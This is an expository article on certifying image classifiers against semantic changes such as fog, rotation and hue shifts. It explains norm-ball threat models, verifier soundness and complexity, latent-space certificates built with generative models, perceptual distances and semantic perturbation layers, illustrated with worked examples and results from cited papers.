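# Certifying robustness to semantic changes made by generative models, and what norm-ball threat models leave out

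## Classifiers, perturbation sets, certificates and generators

A machine-learning model has certified robustness if its answer provably stays the same when its input changes within stated limits. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups, Biggio's and Szegedy's, which independently found that a tiny, deliberately chosen alteration to an input can change a classifier's answer. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples.

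Most robustness proofs cover changes too small to see. A camera on a car also records fog, low sun and crooked signs. Such changes alter nearly every pixel without changing the picture's meaning, and nobody has a formula for many of them. One remedy is to train a second network to produce the changed pictures, then prove that the classifier's answer stays the same for every picture this network can produce within a stated limit.

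### The robustness claim

Write f for the classifier and x for an image, which is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. The network computes a score for every possible label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. A threat model is a statement of which changes to an input the classifier must withstand. For each image x it fixes a perturbation set S(x), which Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe informally as the set of examples that count as equivalent to x. The classifier is robust at x if

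f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in S(x).

This condition compares the classifier's predictions only with each other, not with the true label. A network that misclassifies x and is robust there gives the same wrong label throughout S(x). As Brau and colleagues stress, a proof of robustness therefore shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. So researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which they also have a proof of robustness.

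The usual choice of S(x) is a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance ε of x. A norm measures the size of a change, and most work in the field uses one of two. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.

Suppose an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), is changed to x′ = (0.3, 0.7, 0.7). The change is (0.1, 0.2, −0.2). Its L2 norm is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 and its L-infinity norm is 0.2. Moving only one pixel by 0.3 also gives an L2 norm of 0.3, but exceeds an L-infinity limit of 0.2. Moving all three pixels by 0.2 stays within that limit and gives an L2 norm of about 0.35. With three pixels, the L2 ball is a sphere and the L-infinity ball is a cube, whose corners stick out beyond a sphere of the same radius. They stick out much further in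 real images, because the corners of an L-infinity ball of radius ε are at an L2 distance of ε√m from the centre, where m is the number of pixel values. A 32 by 32 colour photograph has m = 3,072, so the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the nearest points on the faces.

### Certificates and failed attacks

An attack is a search for an image in S(x) that gets a different label. If the search succeeds, the classifier is not robust at x. A failed search does not prove robustness, since a better one might have succeeded. Many defences that looked effective against the attacks of their day were later broken by stronger or better-tuned ones. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, therefore treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robustness. A certificate is a proof that the prediction is constant over all of S(x),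 including the points nobody has tried, so it provides a lower bound.

A certificate has to cover infinitely many images with a finite calculation. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, treats this as a minimisation problem. The margin is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score, and the goal is to find its smallest value over S(x). If that minimum is positive for every rival, no image in S(x) can change the label. The exact minimum is hard to compute, but a positive lower bound for each rival is enough.

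The easiest certificate to work out by hand uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Under the L2 norm, the prediction cannot change within a radius of (margin at x) / (L√2). If L = 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the certified radius is 0.6/1.41, or about 0.42. Computing it takes a single run of the network. But ordinary training leaves L unknown, and multiplying estimates layer by layer gives an L so large that the radius is too small to be useful. The method therefore needs networks built to have a small L.

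A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness over a given S(x). It is sound if it returns "robust" only for robust cases, and complete if it does so for all of them. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "not verified" is sound. Most practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the margin, and when that bound is negative, the user cannot tell whether a counterexample exists or the bound is loose.

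Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate holds with certainty. A probabilistic one comes from a method that, given a case that is not robust, returns "not verified" with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This probability is over the method's own random sampling, not over the distribution of inputs. The main probabilistic method is randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with its majority vote under random noise, so the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original network.

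Even when a verification algorithm is sound, the software that implements it can give wrong answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest whose main track had 3,373 problems. They counted one answer from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, and 94 from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Part of the difficulty is that many verification algorithms assume real numbers while the networks run with rounded ones, so rounding can change the result for a case very close to the decision boundary.

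### What an exact answer costs

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. If we fix which ReLUs pass values on and which return zero, the network becomes linear, and a standard solver can handle it quickly. But k ReLUs can have up to 2^k such patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each, which could have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns.

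They also stated that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result on which later work relies. Roughly, this means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each input stands for a variable that is true (1) or false (0). The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true and 0 if none is, so it computes the clause "a or b or c". The network adds up the values of these clauses, so its output reaches its maximum only when the whole formula is true. Further ReLUs rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A fast method for verifying every such network would therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true.

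*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Deciding whether a property holds for all x′ in S(x) is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete. This distinction doesn't change how long an exact verifier may have to run.

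The result means that every known complete verifier needs exponential time on some networks, though not necessarily on all. Katz and colleagues did prove properties of their aircraft networks, because their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers trained for certifiable robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier timed out on 2,994 problems, about 5%, though the figure was 14% for one of the wider networks. Incomplete verifiers avoid these long runs but are less precise. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

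The number of inputs also affects how hard verification is. The brute-force method enumerates all the linear pieces of a network, and its running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

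### Generators

A generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses the standard set-up, in which z is drawn from a normal distribution. Nearby codes tend to give similar images. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with a random walk that repeatedly adds a little noise to a code and generates an image from the result. Successive images were often, but not always, close to each other.

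A common way to obtain a generator is to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image and returns the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over codes. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and outputs a reconstruction of the image. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as the encoder's Gaussians move away from the prior, a reference distribution that is normally a Gaussian centred on zero. After training, the decoder alone can generate new images from codes drawn from the prior.

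A conditional variational autoencoder takes a second input, which in Wong and Kolter's work is another image. They train on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same scene under different lighting. The encoder maps both images to a code z, and the decoder has to produce x̃ from z and x. Since x already supplies the scene, z mainly has to encode the change. A small network computes the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of the prior over z. After training, they keep a generator G(z, x) that changes a given image x according to z.

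A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator with a discriminator, a network that scores whether an image is real or generated. The two are trained against each other until the generator's images pass for real. A GAN has no encoder, so one has to search for the code for a given photograph.

### Placing the generator before the classifier

Choose a latent ball, that is, all codes with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε, and let S(x) be the set of images G(z, x) that those codes produce. (Wong and Kolter draw the ball in standardised coordinates u and set z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, so that one radius suits every image.) The resulting set of images is usually curved and has no simple description in pixels. None is needed. Every image in S(x) comes from a code in the ball, and every code in the ball gives an image in S(x), so the robustness claim is exactly equivalent to

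f(G(z, x)) = f(x) for all z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε.

The function z ↦ f(G(z, x)) is itself a neural network, called the composed network, whose input is the latent code. This turns a question about images in a complicated set into one about codes in a simple set, which is the form existing verifiers accept. Ladner and colleagues include two benchmarks of this kind. In one, a generator shears handwritten digits and a classifier must still recognise them. The network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them hold the fixed digit image, so only eight vary. In the other, a conditional GAN produces road scenes from five numbers, one for the distance to the car ahead and four for the surroundings. The discriminator also estimates that distance, and the task is to prove that its estimate stays close to the requested value.

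The composed network has fewer inputs than the classifier but more layers. In the brute-force estimate above, a four-layer classifier with 3,072 inputs has an exponent of 3 × 3,072 = 9,216. A composed network with ten layers and eight inputs has an exponent of 9 × 8 = 72. The worst case is still intractable, but the smaller exponent indicates why a short code helps.

### A road sign in fog

Let x be a clear photograph of a 50 km/h sign, 64 by 64 pixels in colour, and let f sort photographs into the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The competition contains classifiers of this sort, with L-infinity balls of radius 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1 the largest radius is about 0.06, and the claim for the pixel ball is

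f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.06.

The claim is that the label stays "50 km/h" under any change that moves each of the 12,288 pixel values by at most 0.06. It does not cover fog that turns the black numerals mid-grey, because that changes some pixel values by several times as much.

Now suppose that somebody has photographed many signs both in clear air and in fog, and has trained a conditional generator G on the pairs. Its code z has eight numbers, and moving z in one direction thickens the fog. Choose ε large enough for the ball to hold the codes of the foggy photographs in the collection. The claim for the latent ball is

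f(G(z, x)) = f(x) for all z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here the label stays "50 km/h" for every version of the photograph that G produces from a code in the ball, whether the fog is a thin haze or the densest the radius allows.

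## What a norm ball around an input includes and omits

The pixel ball around the 50 km/h sign leaves out images of the sign in fog, yet most published certificates cover balls of this kind. Researchers who use norm balls generally concede that the balls are a crude approximation of "harmless changes" and keep using them for practical reasons.

### Why researchers chose norm balls

Someone who claims only that a classifier withstands harmless changes can dismiss any counterexample by calling the change harmful. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, ask researchers to specify a precise threat model for every defence. A norm ball settles such disputes because anyone can measure the distance between two images. It also gives scores that can in principle be computed, such as the average distance from a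 test image to the nearest misclassified one.

According to Mangal and colleagues, the ball was originally kept small so that people would not notice the changes. A change that people cannot see cannot alter what a picture shows, so every image in the ball should keep its label, and nobody has to inspect each one.

Norm balls are also convenient for verifiers. They are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the ball stays inside it, and the minimum of a linear function over them has a simple formula. The smallest value of a score w·x + b over an L-infinity ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an L2 ball, the subtracted term is ε times the L2 norm of the weights. With weights (1, −2, 2), the subtracted terms are 5ε and 3ε. A network isn't linear, but many verifiers bound it above and below by linear functions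 and then apply these formulas.

Finally, fixing the dataset, the norm and the radius lets readers compare a new certified accuracy with earlier ones, even if different methods produced them.

### How far current certificates reach

Brau and colleagues survey Lipschitz networks, which give an L2 certificate from a single run. In their example, a Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 around a photograph from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 colour images. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on the same photograph, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. Both distances are small. A change of L2 norm 0.24, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, moves each by about one brightness level out of 255.

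On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of larger photographs, the main recent advance is in scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. The networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, so the layer-by-layer estimate of the Lipschitz constant does not grow with depth. Earlier methods derived these matrices from unconstrained ones during training, which took considerable computation. *LipNeXt* instead updates each matrix in steps that keep it orthogonal. Its networks improved certified accuracy at L2 radius 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. A radius of 1 is still tiny by human standards. On a 224 by 224 colour image, it permits changing every value by about two thirds of a brightness level, or changing a single value from its minimum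 to its maximum.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite, 74%, was measured under attack and is not certified. They also know of no transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Such certificates are difficult to obtain because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Some certified figures are also wrong. The survey reports that Tobler and colleagues found errors in the code of GloRo, a method for certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 greyscale handwritten digits, at radius 1.58, but attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

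Certified robustness scores can also depend on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small MNIST classifier that differed only in the seed, stopping each once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation between copies was 28.9 percentage points for the share of images certified and 0.057 points for test accuracy.

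Part of this spread comes from the choice of radius. The average falls from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so at radii between these, two copies can get very different scores even if their typical certified radii differ only slightly. On a second dataset, images of the Martian surface with and without frost, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these numbers with the largest gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the 11 papers gave confidence intervals. The comparison is a reason for caution about those gains but does not refute them, because Le and Cao trained with an ordinary loss, while most of the papers use training methods designed to make networks certifiable. Le and Cao did not measure how much networks trained with those methods vary between seeds.

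### Omission: a stroke that moves by one pixel

Suppose a 28 by 28 image is black (0) except for a white (1) vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and 1 pixel wide, which anyone would read as the digit 1. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white, so 40 pixels change by 1. The L2 distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3, and the L-infinity distance is 1.

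An L-infinity ball of radius 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, excludes this shift but contains images that are further away in L2 distance. For example, raising every black pixel to 0.3 and lowering every white pixel to 0.7 changes all 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The result is a washed-out picture of the same stroke in the same place. The ball therefore extends much further in L2 distance along directions that change every pixel a little than along directions that change a few pixels a lot.

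A larger ball doesn't solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include the shifted digit also includes a blank image. The L-infinity ball needs a radius of 1, at which it includes every possible image. The L2 ball needs a radius of 6.3, while erasing the stroke changes only 20 pixels, an L2 distance of about 4.5.

Shifting the stroke by ten pixels gives the same 6.3 as shifting it by one, because the old and new strokes do not overlap in either case. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way also leaves the distance between them unchanged under either norm. Neither norm depends on where the pixels are, so neither measures how far a shape has moved.

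Slight changes to the whole picture also fall outside small L2 balls. A thin haze that changes each of the road sign image's 12,288 pixel values by 0.1 has an L2 norm of about 11.

### Wrong inclusion: small changes that alter the label

Adding a ten-pixel horizontal bar to the top of the stroke turns the 1 into a 7, but the L2 distance is only about 3.2, half that of the shift. No L2 radius therefore gives the right perturbation set for this image. A radius below 3.2 omits the harmless shift, a radius above 6.3 includes the 7, and a radius in between does both.

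Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this conflict arises under any distance that places some image with a different label closer to x than some image with the same label. A classifier that is robust over too large a ball must call the 7 a 1. They call an image like this 7 an invariance-based adversarial example, because the true label has changed but the prediction has not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the same work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme case of a useless classifier that is robust at any radius because it returns the same label for every image.

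Both papers look for invariance-based examples on MNIST. Given a test digit, such as an 8, a program searches the training set for the closest digit with another label, such as a 3, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. The program marks the pixels where the two digits differ strongly, groups them into patches and tries copying different combinations of patches into the 8. A GAN then helps to select a candidate that resembles a 3. This procedure aims for a small L0 norm, which is the number of changed pixels. Its successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the L-infinity norm, the program moves each pixel of the original towards the target digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

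Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an example as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original. They tested several classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. The table compares an undefended network with Binary-ABS, which is designed to be robust and first turns every pixel black or white.

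| Type of change (automated) | Images that people relabelled | Undefended network agrees with people | Binary-ABS agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

At radius 0.4, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% by the usual measure, which assumes that every image in the ball keeps its original label. On the relabelled images, which lie in the same balls, its labels matched people's 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against attacks of increasing radius. Networks trained at larger radii matched people's labels on the altered digits less often.

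They then tested a network whose makers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly throughout an L-infinity ball of radius 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, its prediction matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, it agreed with people in 12% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The proof that the prediction is constant over the ball is valid, but the assumption that the correct label is also constant there is false.

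These experiments were small. Each automated attack produced 100 images, so each agreement percentage is based on only a few dozen. The success rate for L0 is also in doubt, because both papers count 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which leaves 48 successes rather than 55. The pattern was less clear in the earlier version, where the undefended network, like most of the robust ones, agreed with people on none of the L-infinity examples. The result for the certified network depends least on these details, because the proof guarantees the old label on every image in a certified ball, and 88% of the handmade images had a new label.

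Such a network can score well on ordinary test images, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the test set contains few borderline shapes. The number of bright pixels, for instance, is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel, though it is of little use for handwriting in general. When they rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks relied less on such cues and agreed with people more often. Networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

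The same mismatch of distances occurs in photographs. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry has an L2 norm of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photograph has a norm of 24.3. For the L-infinity norm, Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16 brightness levels that makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print. But the strawberry replacement is far outside the L2 radius of 1 used on ImageNet, so the main weakness of certified classifiers for photographs is currently what the norm ball omits, not what it wrongly includes. Wrong inclusion would become a bigger problem if certified radii grew.

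### Attackers who are not confined to a ball

The objection so far has been that the ball contains the wrong images. A separate objection concerns who would produce them. Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who cites security as the reason for studying a set of rules for attackers should give at least one convincing example of a real system where those rules apply.

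Mangal and colleagues, who credit Gilmer's group among others, summarise the complaint that norm balls are both too weak and too strong as a threat model. They are too weak because a real attacker has no reason to keep a change small. Sticking a black square over 10 by 10 white pixels of the road sign changes 300 pixel values by 1, an L2 distance of about 17. They are too strong because they let the attacker set every pixel value separately, which a person standing beside the road cannot do. In some fields, the size of the change does not matter at all. Carlini and colleagues mention malware, where the altered program has to keep doing its damage but need not resemble the original.

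Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm ball is a very limited model of real threats. They defend it as a minimum test because a classifier that fails within a norm ball will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat model. Mangal and colleagues also call robustness within the ball a minimal requirement for security-critical uses.

This reasoning is valid when the realistic perturbation set contains the ball, since a prediction that is constant over a set is constant over every part of it. That condition holds for an attacker who uploads image files, because he can edit any pixel, but not for the person with the sticker. A classifier could withstand every sticker and still fail on pixel noise that no camera would record. The defence therefore rebuts the objection that the ball is too weak, but it rebuts the objection that the ball is too strong only for attackers with direct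 access to the pixels. For other attackers, "almost certainly" is a judgement, and only experiments can show how far robustness to one set carries over to another.

Norm balls are also worth studying for reasons that do not involve an attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. For this purpose, the images in the ball must resemble ones that the system might receive, even if nobody could carry out the attack.

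Mangal and colleagues describe norm-ball robustness as the bedrock of other kinds of robustness. The Lipschitz certificate supports this view, because its proof needs only a distance between inputs and a limit on how fast the scores change with that distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, cited by Brau and colleagues, replaced the pixel distance with a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into another. Their certificate gives the number of edits a text classifier can withstand. Latent certificates also rely on norm-ball verifiers, so better verifiers are useful even to someone who rejects the pixel ball as a threat model.

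### Replacing the pixel distance with a perceptual one

If the pixel distance is the trouble, an obvious repair is to keep the ball and change the distance. The usual candidate is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, which compares two images by their effect on a fixed network rather than pixel by pixel. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use an older image classifier, AlexNet, for this. At each position p in a layer l, the network outputs a vector of numbers. Scaling that vector to length 1 gives g(x) for image x, and the distance is

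d(x, y)² = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (g_{l,p}(x) − g_{l,p}(y))‖₂².

Here N_l is the number of positions in layer l, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights w_l come from human judgements of which images are similar, and the resulting distance matches such judgements better than pixel distances do.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw and colleagues train classifiers against attacks within an LPIPS ball. They conclude that this ball closely approximates the "true perceptual threat model", meaning all changes that fool a classifier but that people cannot see. The LPIPS ball represents invisible changes better than the usual norm ball does, but the threat model by definition excludes visible changes such as fog, a shifted sign or a new viewpoint.

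Laidlaw's group tested its classifiers by attacking them. Voráček and Hein provide what they believe are the first certificates under LPIPS, using a much simpler kind of classifier. A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few reference points for each class, called prototypes, and gives an input the label of the closest one. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest prototype of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the input moves by at most r, the first distance grows to at most a + r and the second shrinks to at least b − r. The label therefore stays the same as long as a + r < b − r, which gives a certified radius of

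(b − a)/2.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the radius is 0.2. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. LPIPS satisfies this rule because it is an L2 distance between lists of features. The certificate is deterministic and requires no search.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein report a certified accuracy under LPIPS that exceeds the accuracy under attack that Laidlaw and colleagues reported for a much larger network, ResNet-50. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the larger network's true robust accuracy may be even lower. The result shows that a network can have a certificate for a perceptual ball without losing accuracy relative to that earlier network.

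The method takes little computation because the classifier labels images using the same distance that defines the ball. For an ordinary classifier, a verifier would have to cover every image within a given LPIPS distance, and that set, like the set of images a generator can produce, has no simple description in pixels. The distance also has the faults of the network that defines it. AlexNet was not trained for robustness, so a pixel change too small to see may alter its features enough to move the image outside the ball. Two images that look different to people may also have nearly the same features.

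Better features could reduce these faults, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that removing them completely is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If some distance placed every image closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label, one example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by choosing the label of the nearest example. Mangal and colleagues make the related claim that semantic similarity cannot be formalised at all.

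A perceptual ball still has a single radius for every kind of change. An LPIPS radius of 0.2 is not enough to tell whether a classifier can read the 50 km/h sign in fog of a given density, because the radius does not indicate how much LPIPS distance that fog adds.

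## Semantic changes written as formulas and placed before the classifier

Some changes, unlike fog, have a known formula whose settings people already understand, such as an angle in degrees. The perturbation set can then contain every image that the formula produces within a stated range, for example all rotations of x by up to 30 degrees. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built a verification method called Semantify-NN on this idea. They write the formula as network layers and place it in front of the classifier. This semantic perturbation layer takes a few parameters ε, such as an angle or a hue shift, and outputs the changed image g(x, ε). The robustness claim is then

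f(g(x, ε)) = f(x) for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ.

When a semantic change is written by hand as a formula, the robustness claim has the same form as the claim for a latent ball, except that the formula replaces the generator, so an existing norm-ball verifier can check it. The ordinary pixel ball is the special case in which every pixel value has its own parameter.

Some changes need no verifier. There are only finitely many ways to shift an image by whole pixels or place a black square on it, so Mohapatra and colleagues ran the classifier on all of them, which took less than 1.4 seconds in every test. Rotation needs a verifier because an angle can take infinitely many values.

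### A layer for brightness and a layer for rotation

For a contrast change c and a brightness change b, the layer computes each pixel value as

x′ = min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1) = ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1).

Since x is fixed, (1 + c)x + b is linear in c and b. The two ReLUs only clip the result to between 0 and 1, so a verifier for ReLU networks can handle this layer without modification. With c = −0.4 and b = 0.32, the road sign image becomes 0.6x + 0.32, a blend of 60% sign and 40% light grey that looks like uniform haze. The pixel values of the black numerals rise from 0 to 0.32, far outside the pixel ball of radius 0.06, although only two parameters have changed. Hue can be handled similarly, because each colour channel rises and falls in straight segments as the hue moves around the colour wheel, and a few ReLUs can reproduce these segments exactly.

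Rotation is harder. To find the value at position (i, j) after a rotation by θ, measured from the centre of the image, the layer first computes where that point came from:

i′ = i cos θ − j sin θ, j′ = j cos θ + i sin θ.

This point usually falls between pixels, so the layer takes a weighted average of the original pixels around it. The weight of the original pixel at (k, l) is proportional to max(0, 1 − d), where d is the distance from (k, l) to (i′, j′). The weight is therefore zero at most angles and has a narrow peak where the point passes close to that pixel.

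### Why the bounds are loose, and how splitting tightens them

A verifier that uses linear bounds has to enclose this peak between two straight lines. Ten pixels from the centre, a rotation of 5.7° moves a point by one pixel, so the peak is about 11° wide at most. If the verifier has to cover a 60° range with the peak in the middle, any straight line above the peak is, on average over that range, at least as high as the peak. The verifier therefore has to allow for a large contribution from that pixel at angles where it contributes nothing, and the same happens for every other pixel.

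Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that when such a verifier certifies a set of images in one run, it certifies every weighted average of those images too. For example, if the white stroke that people read as a 1 is rotated 30° to the left and 30° to the right, the average of the two images is a grey X. A single run over the whole range of rotations can succeed only if the classifier labels this X a 1.

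The remedy is to split the range of angles into pieces and certify every piece, which certifies the whole range. Explicit splitting runs the verifier once per piece, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces. For rotation, Mohapatra and colleagues needed about 40,000 pieces to get good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they added implicit splitting. Within one run, the verifier computes the range of each neuron's input separately for every piece, merges these ranges, and builds a single set of linear bounds that all the pieces share.

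For a classifier trained on the German road signs, the average certified rotation was 0.04° without splitting and 0.2° with ten implicit pieces. Using explicit pieces of half a degree, each split into 100 implicit pieces, raised the average to 31.5°. A grid search found label-changing rotations at 33.4° on average, which left little room for improvement. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, where one network had a certified average of 14.8° and an attack average of 37.5°.

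### Comparison with pixel-ball verification

A norm-ball verifier can also handle a hue shift without any new layer. It can certify a pixel ball large enough to cover the computed range of movement of each pixel value under the shift. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this baseline with a single radius for all pixels and with a separate radius for each pixel. The table gives the average certified change for the road-sign classifier. Hue is in degrees on the colour wheel, and saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

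| Change | Pixel ball, one radius | Pixel ball, separate radii | Layer | Layer with splitting | Smallest change found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.9° | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation | 0.0095 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

Separate radii help only a little because the verifier still lets every pixel change independently. A hue shift changes all pixels together, and the layer keeps those changes linked.

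The paper's introduction claims certificates two to three orders of magnitude larger than the baselines' even without splitting. But in its results for hue, saturation and lightness, the certificates are about 40 to 110 times larger than the single-radius baseline's and 8 to 47 times larger than the stronger baseline's. The averages come from 200 images with "random targeted attacks", which appears to mean one randomly chosen wrong label per image. Certificates against all wrong labels would be smaller.

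### DeepG

Semantify-NN bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately, and the slack from each step carries over into the next. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with DeepG, which treats the whole transformation as one function from the parameters to each pixel value. DeepG bounds that function in three steps, which the paper illustrates with one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by an angle φ between 0 and 45°.

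First, DeepG samples some angles φ and computes the pixel's value at each. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which has the smallest average gap to the five points of all straight lines that lie on or below them.

This line may still be too high at unsampled angles. In the second step, DeepG computes a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the pixel value can change with the angle. Within any interval, the error can exceed its value at the midpoint by at most this limit times half the interval's width. DeepG keeps subdividing the interval with the worst bound until it has estimated the largest error to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, it finds an error of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.

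Third, DeepG lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the pixel's true value at every angle in the range. The same procedure produces an upper line, and a standard verifier then receives both lines for every pixel. All the lines depend on the same angle, so the verifier keeps some information about how the pixels change together.

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with an earlier method that gives each pixel a fixed interval of possible values. They tested 100 images per dataset and left out those that the network misclassified before any transformation. The attack tried 100 random transformations of each image.

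| Dataset and change | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% | 0% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 0% | 54.2% | 5.6% |

In the last row, about 40% of the images have neither a certificate nor a known counterexample.

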